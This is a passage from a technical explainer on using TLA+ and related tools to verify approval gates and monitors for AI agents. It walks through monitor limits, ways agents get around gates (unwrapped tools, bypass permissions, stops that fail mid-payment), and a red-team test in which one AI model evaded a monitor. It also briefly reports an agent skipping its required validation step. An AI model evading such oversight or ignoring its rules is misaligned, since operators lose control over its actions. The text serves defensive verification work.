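Probabilistic model checkers are made for claims about rates. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next, estimated from recorded runs. In one example, a household agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded moves from that state, so the estimated probability of that move is 16.85%. A checker then calculates the chance that the run will stay safe, and the monitor intervenes when that chance falls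 below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the task completion it achieved without a monitor.

These estimates describe how the agent behaved in the past, so they may be misleading if the company replaces the model or an attacker steers the agent into new behavior. A check with an unconstrained agent doesn't have this weakness, but it gives no rates.

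### Secrets

Suppose agents A and B share a gate, and B should learn nothing about A's payments. In one run, A asks for a large payment and the gate answers B's next request with "busy". In another run, A asks for nothing and the gate answers the same request with "accepted". Neither run breaks a rule by itself, but the difference between them lets B work out what A did. In a 2010 paper, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements that compare several runs *hyperproperties*. A TLA+ formula is true or false of a single run, so it cannot state such a requirement about the original gate.

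Self-composition gets around this by specifying two copies of the gate as one system. Both copies receive the same requests from B, but A's requests may differ between the copies. Secrecy then becomes the ordinary invariant `reply1 = reply2`, where the two variables hold the replies B receives from each copy.

This simple version raises false alarms if the gate sometimes answers "busy" for unrelated reasons, such as a slow network. A better requirement is that whatever B sees in a run should also be possible with different secrets. In the slides *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA*, this means roughly that for any two runs that start with the same public values, there must be a run that starts exactly like one of them and shows the same public values as the other throughout. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, extend self-composition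 to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all those they had seen that express security conditions. The slides add that the technique needs a logic that, like TLA+, ignores stuttering steps, which let one copy wait while the other catches up.

Doubling can add a huge number of states, because each state of one copy may occur with any state of the other. A doubled version of MongoDB's transaction check, which has 8.45 million states, could have as many as 71 trillion. Labelling the data and tracking the labels takes less computation, since "nothing labelled confidential reaches B" is an ordinary invariant. Tether does this. If a script reads a confidential file and then writes another file, Tether treats the new file as confidential even if the script copied nothing into it. It therefore blocks some harmless actions. Labels also miss leaks in which no data moves, such as the "busy"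 reply, and Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether cannot precisely guarantee secrecy in the full sense.

### Deadlines

Steps in a behaviour have an order but no duration, so "the gate stops within two seconds" needs a clock among the variables.

```
Tick == /\ stopPending => now < deadline
        /\ now' = now + 1
        /\ UNCHANGED <<stopPending, deadline>>
```

Here `now` is the time in seconds. When somebody presses the stop button, another action sets `stopPending` to true and `deadline` to `now + 2`. `Tick` then cannot move the clock past the deadline until the gate has stopped and `stopPending` is false again.

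As written, the specification assumes what the team wants to find out. Engineers therefore put the limits on the parts of the system, for example one second for the network to deliver the command and one second for the gate to act on it. The checker can then work out whether the whole stop takes at most two seconds. Engineers have to measure whether the real network and gate keep to those limits. If the specification contains no step by which the gate can stop, the check passes even though the gate never stops, because the clock stays at the deadline forever and no state violates the time limit.

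### What a monitor can enforce

The claims so far have been about the gate's design, but teams also need to know which rules a gate can impose on a running agent. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts Schneider's result from 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches an agent's actions and can do nothing except halt the agent.

When a monitor halts a run, it can base that decision only on the actions so far. If the agent could still have complied with the rule, the monitor may have stopped a run that would have complied. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if every forbidden run reaches a point after which nothing the agent does could bring the run back into compliance. Rules of this kind are safety properties. "The agent eventually returns the money it borrowed" is not a safety property, because the agent always has time left to return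 the money. Halting the agent before it does so would guarantee that it never returns the money.

Many useful rules are safety properties. Li and colleagues describe an agent that processed dashboard camera video and whose rules required it to validate intermediate results before using them. The agent estimated the camera's motion, skipped the validation and passed the estimate to the next program. Each call was permissible by itself, and the final output passed its format check. A monitor that records earlier calls can block the agent when it tries to use the unvalidated estimate.

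Later research covers monitors that can also change a run by delaying, dropping or inserting actions. Suppose every payment must eventually have a receipt. A monitor that can delay actions can hold each payment until the agent files the receipt, then release both. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to let the payment go out before anyone can tell whether a receipt will follow.

Tether holds actions back in a similar way. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and intercepts network requests, then commits or discards the results according to the policy. VIGIL blocks a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a precondition. But it checks an obligation that depends on a later step only when the run ends, which may be too late to prevent damage.

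Schneider's result limits what a monitor can enforce, but not what engineers can check with TLA+. They can check that a gate eventually sends every approved payment, because they control the gate's steps. However, they cannot build a gate that forces an agent to finish its work.

### When another tool fits better

Many gates decide using only the current request, so there is no order of events to explore. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a formula, suits such rules better than TLC. In August, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verifier for rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). The verifier translates a rule into a formula for the Z3 constraint solver and looks for an input that breaks a stated requirement.

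In one of Google's examples, an AI agent tidies up a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 in production. The agent drops a pair of brackets, and the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier shows the difference with a concrete case, a request for port 443 outside production. In another example, a policy should refuse any workload that has neither an approval nor an administrator behind it, but its first line admits all privileged workloads to production. The verifier finds a privileged workload that has neither and is still admitted.

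The search covers all possible integers, whereas TLC would have to try them one at a time. But the verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a suspected problem depends on a custom function it cannot translate. The search also goes only as deep into nested data as the user has set.

In the workload example, approval is an input that is either true or false. The verifier can show that the rule refuses a request without approval, but not that the approval was still valid when the workload started. A reviewer may have withdrawn it in between. TLA+ is the right tool for checking whether the workload can start after a withdrawal, so a team could easily need both tools.

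Other policies require the monitor to remember earlier actions. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor must allow the first and block the second. TLA+ can express this policy, but someone would have to rewrite it as a program to enforce it. Sistla and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so the same text is both the specification and the policy that runs. They proved seven invariants of a 24-rule policy for runs of any length, including that secret data never enters the text the model works from.

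The proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", which a separate program infers from the agent's calls to the operating system. That program had gaps, including one involving a second name for the same file. When Sistla and colleagues told another AI model to get past the monitor, it succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none by the third version. On recorded runs that contained only actions Tether can model, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of the harmless runs, while Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% and wrongly blocked 9.7%. The comparison favours Tether, since it could handle all the runs and its developers had refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks.

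A team with one policy engine and someone who can handle proofs has good reason to consider Lean. TLA+ fits better when the difficulty comes from several processes that act at once, crash and recover, because the TLC model checker explores the possible orders of their steps without requiring a proof.

Cryptography also needs different tools. If one server sends an approval to another as a signed token, a TLA+ specification usually assumes that nobody can forge the token. Protocol provers such as Tamarin and ProVerif model an attacker who intercepts, stores and recombines messages, and search for ways the attacker could learn a secret or pass off an old token as new. They normally treat the signature scheme itself as unbreakable.

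A fixed specification is also awkward when the system's structure keeps changing. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* describes an agent that reads personal data and passes it to another agent that can post in a public channel. Neither agent has a bug, but the combination is dangerous. The post recommends storing agents, tools and permissions in a database and searching it for paths from an untrusted source to a powerful tool. A company can repeat the search after every change, but the search finds only patterns that somebody thought to look for.

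### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending formal guarantees far beyond software. They would equip AI systems with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence when people are trying to defeat the safeguards, and give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

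A TLA+ specification of a gate has the same three components on a small scale, with TLC as the verifier. Its world model covers nothing that happens after the payment leaves the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that covers every future effect relevant to safety, but their critics doubt anyone can build one.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics or biology. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. The measurements needed to start such a simulation do not exist either. A project at Google took years to map one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will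 remove these obstacles before the dangers arrive. He adds that even someone with a valid proof would be unsure whether the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be correct without giving the temperature. She argues that one could rule out infection by a virus by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Martinez Suñe argues that the programme doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because its specifications may contain probabilities.

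Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, calls the programme "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's post. He finds it laughable to claim that anyone can build models of this cautious kind that still prove something useful. Proving something useful is the hard part, because a model that allows anything to happen is never wrong but proves nothing.

The unconstrained agent in a gate's specification is a cautious model of this kind, because it can make any request the real agent might make. The model still yields useful results because the gate's rules limit what can follow from a request, and engineers can state those rules exactly. Nobody has a comparable description of a human body or of public opinion, so Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections are much stronger for claims about those than for claims about a gate.

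The two sides nearly agree about software. Dickson recommends that developers of powerful AI systems verify their code, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Ammann thinks securing critical software would be a major achievement even if the methods were never applied to physical systems, and she considers chatbots a poor fit because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety.

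They disagree about how much of the danger verified software would remove. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Perfect code would leave the other 80%. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents.

Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers the DNA objection with a design that resembles an approval gate. In a comment on Ammann's post, he says a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI system and the DNA synthesiser would reject everything else. He says he never meant a computer to work out which sequences are safe. Engineers could use TLA+ to check that no sequence outside the list reaches the synthesiser. They would still depend on the board's biologists for the list, and on the hardware's designers to keep anyone from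 rewiring the machine.

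## Modelling an approval gate and an agent that may do anything

A gate for an agent's payments holds each request until a reviewer approves or rejects it, makes the approved payments, and makes no more payments once somebody stops the gate. A complete TLA+ specification of this gate takes fewer than 50 lines. It begins with a constant, the variables and their initial values.

```
---- MODULE Gate ----
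EXTENDS Naturals, Sequences, FiniteSets
CONSTANT Req
ASSUME IsFiniteSet(Req)
VARIABLES status, runs, stopped, granted, refused, log
vars == <<status, runs, stopped, granted, refused, log>>

Init ==
  /\ status  = [r \in Req |-> "idle"]
  /\ runs    = [r \in Req |-> 0]
  /\ stopped = FALSE
  /\ granted = {}
  /\ refused = {}
  /\ log     = <<>>
```

`EXTENDS` imports standard definitions for numbers, lists and finite sets. `Req` is the set of requests the agent could make. The specification doesn't list these requests, so an engineer supplies two or three when running TLC. The `ASSUME` line shows readers what kind of value to supply. *General Tips*, a page on the teaching site learntla.com, recommends doing this for every constant.

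`status` is a table of the stage each request has reached: idle, held, approved, rejected or done. The expression `[r \in Req |-> "idle"]` is the table with "idle" for every request. `runs` counts how many times each payment has gone out. A correct gate never takes this count above 1, but a true-or-false variable could not show a double payment, so `runs` has to be a number. `stopped` becomes true when the gate receives a stop.

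The last three are history variables, which only record past events. `granted` is the set of requests the reviewer has approved, `refused` is the set the reviewer has rejected, and `log` lists the payments in order. No step depends on them, so deleting them would not change which payments go out. They are useful because a status of "done" does not show whether anybody approved the request.

### The steps

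```
Submit(r) ==
  /\ ~stopped
  /\ status[r] = "idle"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "held"]
  /\ UNCHANGED <<runs, stopped, granted, refused, log>>

Approve(r) ==
  /\ ~stopped
  /\ status[r] = "held"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "approved"]
  /\ granted' = granted \cup {r}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<runs, stopped, refused, log>>

Reject(r) ==
  /\ status[r] = "held"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "rejected"]
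  /\ refused' = refused \cup {r}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<runs, stopped, granted, log>>

Execute(r) ==
  /\ ~stopped
  /\ status[r] = "approved"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
  /\ runs' = [runs EXCEPT ![r] = runs[r] + 1]
  /\ log' = Append(log, r)
  /\ UNCHANGED <<stopped, granted, refused>>

Stop ==
  /\ stopped' = TRUE
  /\ UNCHANGED <<status, runs, granted, refused, log>>

Next ==
  \/ Stop
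  \/ \E r \in Req : Submit(r) \/ Approve(r) \/ Reject(r) \/ Execute(r)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
====
```

The lines at the top of each action that have no prime are its *guard*, the conditions under which the step is possible. The other lines give the new value of every variable. `Append(log, r)` is the list `log` with `r` added at the end.

`Reject` is the only step on a request that is still possible after a stop, because rejecting a request cannot cause a payment. `Approve` could also do without its `~stopped` condition, because `Execute` has its own. `Stop` is always possible, and no step sets `stopped` back to false, so this gate cannot restart. If the agent submits two requests, the reviewer approves one, and the operator then stops the gate, then the approved request stays approved for ever and neither request is paid.

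### Who takes each step

The formulas do not show who performs each action, so the specification's author has to keep track of that. Michael Jackson, who writes about software requirements, divides every system into the machine, which its designers control, and the world, which they do not. *The World and the Machine*, an essay on Hillel Wayne's website, applies this distinction to a bank. A customer with $5 writes two cheques for $4 each, and both pass the balance check before either withdrawal happens. The bank can process cheques one at a time, but it cannot control when customers write them. Similarly, a gate's designers cannot fix it by assuming that the agent will wait for an answer before sending its next request.

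| Step | Who decides on it | What the gate must do |
|---|---|---|
| `Submit` | The agent | Ignore repeats, and anything sent after a stop |
| `Approve`, `Reject` | The reviewer | Ignore decisions on requests that are not held, and approvals after a stop |
| `Stop` | The operator | Accept it at any time |
| `Execute` | The gate | Pay only approved requests, and only before a stop |

A guard on an agent's step is a requirement on the gate. The agent can still send a request after a stop, but the guard on `Submit` means that the gate does not record it. None of the six variables changes, so the event is a stuttering step. The gate's code must contain the same check for the specification to describe it correctly.

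Like `Ask` in the classifier example, `Submit` places no condition on which request the agent makes, when or why. Computer Things' *Adversarial Nondeterminism* (2021) compares such a free choice to testing a noughts-and-crosses program against an opponent who plays every possible reply, each on its own copy of the board. The program has a bug if it loses on any board. `Approve` likewise lets the reviewer approve any held request, so the specification also covers careless and deceived reviewers.

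*Modeling Adversaries with TLA+*, another essay on Wayne's website, describes an adversary as somebody who can do everything other participants can and more. In its example, computers in a ring pass on a signal, and the rule is that the signal has reached all of them by the time it returns to the leader. The first version designates some computers as attackers but gives them no way to attack, and the rule holds. The next version lets an attacker claim to have received the signal when it hasn't. The last computer in the ring can then signal the leader at once, which breaks the rule.

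An agent that can only send requests needs no extra steps of this kind, because `Submit` already allows every request. An agent's ability to forge approvals is harder to notice, because the formula `Approve` and TLC's verdict would stay the same even though `granted` would no longer mean that a person had agreed. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) specifies a similar gate and leaves the authenticity of decisions out of the TLA+ model. Khan's software, SoundGate, handles it separately by requiring each decision to carry a code computed with a secret key.

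### What the gate can see

Any TLA+ action can read any variable, but a real component can read only its own memory and the messages it has received. A specification can therefore let a component act on information it wouldn't have, a mistake that Murat Demirbas, who co-wrote MongoDB's transaction specification, calls "illegal knowledge". His blog post *TLA+ modeling tips* (2025) ranks it among the most common modelling errors and recommends reading through the whole specification just to look for it.

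`Execute` reads `stopped`, so `stopped` has to represent a value in the gate's own memory. It becomes true when the stop command reaches the gate, which may be some time after the operator pressed the button. To model that delay, an engineer would add a variable for the button and a step that delivers the command.

According to Demirbas (2026), in *Thinking in TLA+*, a guard tolerates old information if it stays true once it is true, or if only the component's own steps can make it false. Only `Execute` changes an approved request, so the gate can check `status[r] = "approved"` early and act on it later. The operator can make `~stopped` false at any moment, so the gate can't rely on an old reading of it. If reviewers could withdraw approvals, the approval check would have the same weakness.

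### When the check and the payment are separate steps

`Execute` checks for a stop, makes the payment and updates the records in one *atomic*, or indivisible, step. Whoever writes the specification must therefore decide when a payment counts as made. Khan treats an effect as happening at its commit point, such as the request that captures a payment, after which the tool cannot undo the effect on its own. In the gate, the commit point is when `runs` goes up.

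A programmer might implement `Execute` like this:

```
if not stopped:
    bank.pay(request)
```

A stop can arrive after the first line has run and before the bank takes the money. The split variant of the specification models this by adding the status "running" and replacing `Execute` with two actions.

```
Begin(r) ==
  /\ ~stopped
  /\ status[r] = "approved"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "running"]
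  /\ UNCHANGED <<runs, stopped, granted, refused, log>>

Finish(r) ==
  /\ status[r] = "running"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
  /\ runs' = [runs EXCEPT ![r] = runs[r] + 1]
  /\ log' = Append(log, r)
  /\ UNCHANGED <<stopped, granted, refused>>
```

In `Next`, `Begin(r) \/ Finish(r)` replaces `Execute(r)`. `Begin` checks for a stop and `Finish` does not, so if `Stop` happens between them, the payment still goes out.

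Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program acts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that agents are exposed to this flaw because successive tool calls are not atomic.

Khan's tests show how common the split shape is in software for running agents. He cancelled runs in five Python frameworks (LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI) while a tool was working on a separate thread. In all five, the tool's effect took place after the caller had learned of the cancellation. In three of them he also ran the tool as a coroutine, which Python can interrupt while it waits, and the cancellation worked. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the effect took place even without a separate thread. Whether a stop works can therefore depend on implementation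 details that the operator never sees.

Some designers choose the split shape on purpose. In *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, the agent's code checks for a stop request at checkpoints between actions. The framework's designers preferred this to forcibly killing a thread, which can leave shared data half changed. However, a stop request that arrives during an action has to wait for the next checkpoint.

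A second check of `stopped` just before the call to the bank would shorten the gap but not close it. A lock could close it if the gate held the lock during each payment and a stop command also needed it. `stopped` would then become true either before the whole payment or after it, as `Execute` assumes, but the stop might have to wait for the bank. SoundGate decides under a lock, but the tool contacts the bank only after the gate has released the request. Khan accepts that the gate cannot stop a payment that is already released and in flight.

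Approval and payment are separate steps in both versions of the specification because hours may pass between them. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves a snapshot of the request and lets the agent work on other tasks. When the approval arrives, a callback resumes the saved request. `Execute` and `Begin` each need their own check because the operator may have stopped the gate in the meantime.

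Large steps are appealing because concurrent systems are easier to reason about when they have fewer separate atomic actions, as Lamport and Fred Schneider explain in *Pretending Atomicity*. They prove a theorem that lets engineers combine several small steps into one. Demirbas recommends starting with large steps to get the basic design right, then splitting them and checking again.

### Payments that go around the gate

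Only `Execute` raises `runs`, so every payment in the specification passes through the gate. We assumed this when we wrote the specification, which has no step in which the agent pays by another route, so TLC's results are not evidence for it. The assumption that every effect passes through the gate is called *complete mediation*. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among their principles for secure design in 1975. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

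Designers of agent monitors usually state their assumption that the monitor cannot be bypassed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor. *Agenra* (2026), a language for rules about an agent's tool calls, requires protection for both the monitor and the path by which calls reach the tools. Its own barrier is inside a Python process and does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that can run such code there might get around it.

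An extra action makes the assumption visible in the specification.

```
CONSTANT Unwrapped

Bypass(r) ==
  /\ r \in Unwrapped
  /\ runs[r] < 2
  /\ runs' = [runs EXCEPT ![r] = runs[r] + 1]
  /\ UNCHANGED <<status, stopped, granted, refused, log>>
```

`Unwrapped` is the set of payments that the agent can also make without the gate, for example through a forgotten login. The engineer adds `Bypass(r)` to the choices in `Next`. The condition `runs[r] < 2` allows a double payment but keeps the number of states finite. If `Unwrapped` is empty, the gate behaves as before, and the assumption that every payment goes through it is now a setting that an auditor can question. If `Unwrapped` contains any payment, the first step of a run can be an unapproved payment that is missing from the log. Such payments remain possible even after the gate is stopped.

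The gate still never records a request as both approved and rejected, because `Bypass` doesn't change those sets. Engineers can also limit a claim to the gate's own steps. *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+* does this for a controller meant to keep a number between 2 and 4 while outside forces may set it to anything from 0 to 10. No controller could keep the number in range at all times, but TLC confirms that this controller's own steps never move it out of range.

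`Bypass` has close counterparts in real products. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists the permission levels of the coding agent Claude Code, from asking about everything dangerous to `bypassPermissions`, which has no gates.

Whether `Unwrapped` is empty depends on how the company has set up its computers. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that the gate must sit outside the language model and must also cover every path. The simplest method is to wrap each tool in code that calls the gate first. If a programmer forgets to wrap one, its payments go out and nobody notices. Khan therefore also used the Linux kernel to let a tool connect over the network only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the bank. Files, shared memory and connections between programs on the same machine need a further filter. Without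 it, a test tool got data out by all three routes, and adding the filter blocked them all. A tool that exploits a flaw in the kernel could still escape.

*Kairos* (2026) moves the monitor to the point where data enters and leaves an isolated environment. There it observes everything that crosses the boundary, whereas a monitor on tool calls observes only the actions that the agent declares.

### An environment that is too tidy

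A specification can also pass because it assumes that the people and machines around the gate behave better than they really do. In SoundGate, if a reviewer rejected a request that the gate had already released, the gate still recorded the rejection, so its records contradicted each other. Model checking exposed this defect because Khan's specification lets any decision arrive at any time. He changed the gate to refuse late decisions.

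The guard `status[r] = "held"` in `Reject` describes a gate with this repair. But an engineer who simply took it for granted that reviewers decide only on held requests would have written the same line, and TLC would have passed a gate with the defect. It is safer to let the reviewer click at any time and to specify what the gate does in response. A careless gate might do this:

```
RejectAnyTime(r) ==
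  /\ status' = IF status[r] = "held"
               THEN [status EXCEPT ![r] = "rejected"]
               ELSE status
  /\ refused' = refused \cup {r}
  /\ UNCHANGED <<runs, stopped, granted, log>>
```

With this action in place of `Reject`, a reviewer can approve a payment and then reject it, after which the gate records the rejection but pays anyway. The team then has to decide whether a late rejection should cancel the payment or produce an error message, a question that doesn't come up in the tidier version.

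*Agenra* states two assumptions of the same kind. Its formal results hold for one call at a time, so they do not cover two calls that arrive together. Its bounded analysis also assumes that its models of the tools and reviewers include every relevant run.

The example gate also simplifies repeats, since each request in `Req` goes from idle to done at most once. If an agent sends the same payment again under a new identifier, the specification treats it as a different request. The reviewer may approve both, and `runs` is then 1 for each, even though the supplier has received the money twice. Khan's integrations avoid this by building the identifier from the payment itself, for example from the number of the order being refunded, so a retry has the same identifier as the original.

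The model also leaves out crashes. Saeed Farrokhi, who is specifying how an agent recovers from them, asked the TLA+ mailing list in *Review request* how best to model the boundary between a record on disk and an effect that nobody can undo. In the split gate, one answer is to divide `Finish` again, into `Send`, which would raise `runs`, and `Record`, which would set the status to done and write to the log. A crash between the two could return the request to approved, which leads to a double payment. Neither `Execute` nor `Finish` can show this, because each makes and records the payment in the same step.

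A less obvious mistake is to put a condition on the environment that contradicts another condition. *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+* originally claimed that if the outside forces act only finitely often, the controller eventually brings the number into range and keeps it there. TLC found no violation. Markus Kuppe, the lead developer of TLC, then noticed that the definition of an outside step allowed any new value from 0 to 10, so it also covered every step of the controller. The condition thus required the controller to stop acting eventually, while a fairness condition required it to act forever. No run could satisfy both, so any claim would have passed, and the check gave no evidence for this one. The claim turned out to be true once the definition excluded the controller's own steps.

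## Writing an invariant for each class of violation

The payment gate's specification describes what the agent, the reviewer, the operator and the gate may do, but it does not yet contain a rule that the gate must never break. To write one, an engineer first describes a forbidden event in a plain sentence, such as "the gate makes a payment that nobody approved", then checks whether a single state could show that the event has happened. If so, the rule can be an invariant. Otherwise, the engineer adds a history variable or writes an action property.

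After writing the formula, the engineer should look for bad runs that it still allows. People tend to skip this step because a formula that allows too much passes TLC's check just as a good one does.

### Approvals, repeats and refusals

```
ApprovedFirst == \A r \in Req : runs[r] > 0 => r \in granted
PaidOnce      == \A r \in Req : runs[r] <= 1
RefusedUnpaid == \A r \in Req : r \in refused => runs[r] = 0
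```

`ApprovedFirst` can express a rule about order without mentioning time because TLC checks it in every reachable state. If the gate paid before the reviewer approved, then between those two steps `runs[r]` would be 1 while `r` was not in `granted`. For the same reason, `granted` must never lose a member. If the specification removed a request from `granted` when a reviewer withdrew approval, a withdrawal after a properly approved payment would violate the rule.

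A small difference in wording can make an invariant miss a violation. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for authorising each tool call in advance, requires that no call executes unless the decision is ALLOW. The formula in *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, requires only that the authorisation check "has been evaluated" before the action. For the payment gate, the equivalent invariant would be `runs[r] > 0 => r \in granted \cup refused`, which holds even if the gate pays a request that the reviewer rejected. The surrounding text in *Faramesh* suggests a stricter requirement, but a model checker would check only the formula.

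`ApprovedFirst` also allows two payments after one approval, so the gate needs `PaidOnce` as well.

In the gate as written, no request is both approved and rejected, so `ApprovedFirst` already implies `RefusedUnpaid`. `RefusedUnpaid` becomes useful when the spec includes the carelessly written action `RejectAnyTime`, which lets the gate pay after a late rejection. In that run, `ApprovedFirst` still holds but `RefusedUnpaid` fails.

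However, `RefusedUnpaid` also fails if the reviewer clicks "reject" after the money has gone, when the gate has done nothing wrong. To forbid only payments that follow a refusal, the engineer needs an action property:

```
[][\A r \in Req : r \in refused => runs'[r] = runs[r]]_vars
```

### Missing records

The variable `log` is a list, so the rule about records first needs the set of its entries.

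```
Logged   == {log[i] : i \in 1..Len(log)}
Recorded == \A r \in Req : runs[r] > 0 => r \in Logged
```

`Execute` makes the payment and writes the log entry in one step, so `Recorded` holds. In real software these are usually separate steps. If the program writes the entry after the payment, a crash in between leaves a payment with no record, and TLC will find that run if the specification includes the crash. If the program writes the entry first, `Recorded` still holds after a crash, but the log may list payments that never went out. This is usually preferable, because an auditor can follow up an entry without a payment but has no way to know about a payment without an entry.

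It is tempting to compare totals instead. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, write security principles for agent protocols as TLA+ invariants, and their rule for complete audit trails is that there are always at least as many audit records as messages. When this rule fails, some message certainly has no record. When it holds, there may still be a gap. Suppose a gate pays invoices A and B and logs A twice. There are two payments and two records, but none for B. `Recorded` fails in this case, because it requires an entry for B itself. A stricter version also rules out duplicate entries:

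```
\A r \in Req : Cardinality({i \in 1..Len(log) : log[i] = r}) = runs[r]
```

*Pramana* (2026), a protocol for verifying the claims agents make to each other, avoids the counting problem in its TLA+ specification by keeping the audit trail as a sequence of records, each tagged with the action that produced it. An invariant can then require a particular record. But every possible history becomes a separate state, so the specification limits the trail to six records. With that limit, its three models have 38,563 distinct states in total.

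None of these formulas prevents somebody from reordering old entries. For that, the engineer can require every step to keep the existing log as the beginning of the new one:

```
[][Len(log') >= Len(log) /\ SubSeq(log', 1, Len(log)) = log]_vars
```

### Payments after a stop

A payment may have gone out before the gate was stopped, so a state in which both have happened isn't necessarily a violation. The rule therefore has to restrict the steps from one state to the next.

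```
NoneAfterStop == [][stopped => runs' = runs]_vars
```

Every step that begins with the gate stopped must leave all the payment counts unchanged. The formula for this requirement contains a primed variable, so it can't be an invariant. In the mailing list thread *Consensus spec safety in Paxos example*, Kalinnikov (2024) asked about a specification in which several computers agree on one value. Its invariant is that the set `chosen` has at most one member. This invariant alone would allow the chosen value to change from one step to the next, so he suggested adding `chosen' = chosen` once a value exists. Another member of the list answered that invariants are about single states. The original invariant was enough here because the specification lets the computers choose a value only when `chosen` is empty.

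Another way to write the stop rule is with a history variable. If the first `Stop` copies `runs` into a new variable `atStop`, the rule becomes the ordinary invariant `stopped => runs = atStop`.

`NoneAfterStop` holds for the gate with `Execute` but fails for the split version. TLC's counterexample has five steps: `Submit`, `Approve`, `Begin`, `Stop`, `Finish`. A team that cannot close this gap with a lock can still check a weaker claim, that no payment begins after a stop:

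```
[][stopped => \A r \in Req :
      status'[r] = "running" => status[r] = "running"]_vars
```

The team should then tell operators that payments already in flight will go through.

`NoneAfterStop` allows another bad run, in which a restart sets `stopped` back to false and the gate pays again. The property `[][stopped => stopped']_vars` rules out that reset.

### Delegated permissions and old credentials

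An agent often hands part of its work to another agent, along with the permissions to do it. Zheng and Zhang require that the permissions an agent passes on are a subset of its own. With new variable names, their invariant is:

```
\A a, b \in Agents : a # b => lent[a][b] \subseteq own[a]
```

Here `#` means "is not equal to", `lent[a][b]` is the set of permissions `a` has passed to `b`, and `own[a]` is the set `a` had originally. If agent A may only read invoices but gives B permission to pay them, the invariant fails. It also fails if B passes on a permission it received from A, because that permission wasn't in B's original set.

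A company that wants to allow such chains could compare `lent[a][b]` with everything `a` currently holds. But then two agents could each hold a permission only because the other had lent it, even after the person who first granted it had taken it back. The version with original permissions may also let B keep a permission that A has since lost.

Zheng and Zhang also require credentials to end with the session:

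```
\A s \in Sessions : session[s] = "closed" => cred[s] = "revoked"
```

This invariant fails if the software closes the session in one step and revokes the credential in the next, even if nobody uses the credential in between. On the other hand, it can hold while a service that saved an old list of valid credentials goes on accepting a revoked one. The harm comes from use, so a better rule counts the requests that services accept in each session:

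```
[][\A s \in Sessions : session[s] = "closed" => uses'[s] = uses[s]]_vars
```

### Approvals that go stale

Suppose an agent prepares a software release and somebody withdraws the only approval before the agent publishes it. The files and the destination haven't changed, so a version check passes and the release goes out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes *commit-time authorization* to prevent this. It requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment that effect becomes permanent. A justification has five parts: a live approval, up-to-date facts on which the approval depended, completion of any earlier steps it required, a match between the approved effect and the actual one, and permission to use the chosen route.

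A simplified version for the payment gate has three of these parts.

```
Fresh(r) == \E a \in Approvals :
               /\ live[a]
               /\ covers[a] = r
               /\ seen[a] = version[r]

NoStaleUse == [][\A r \in Req :
                    runs'[r] > runs[r] => Fresh(r)]_vars
```

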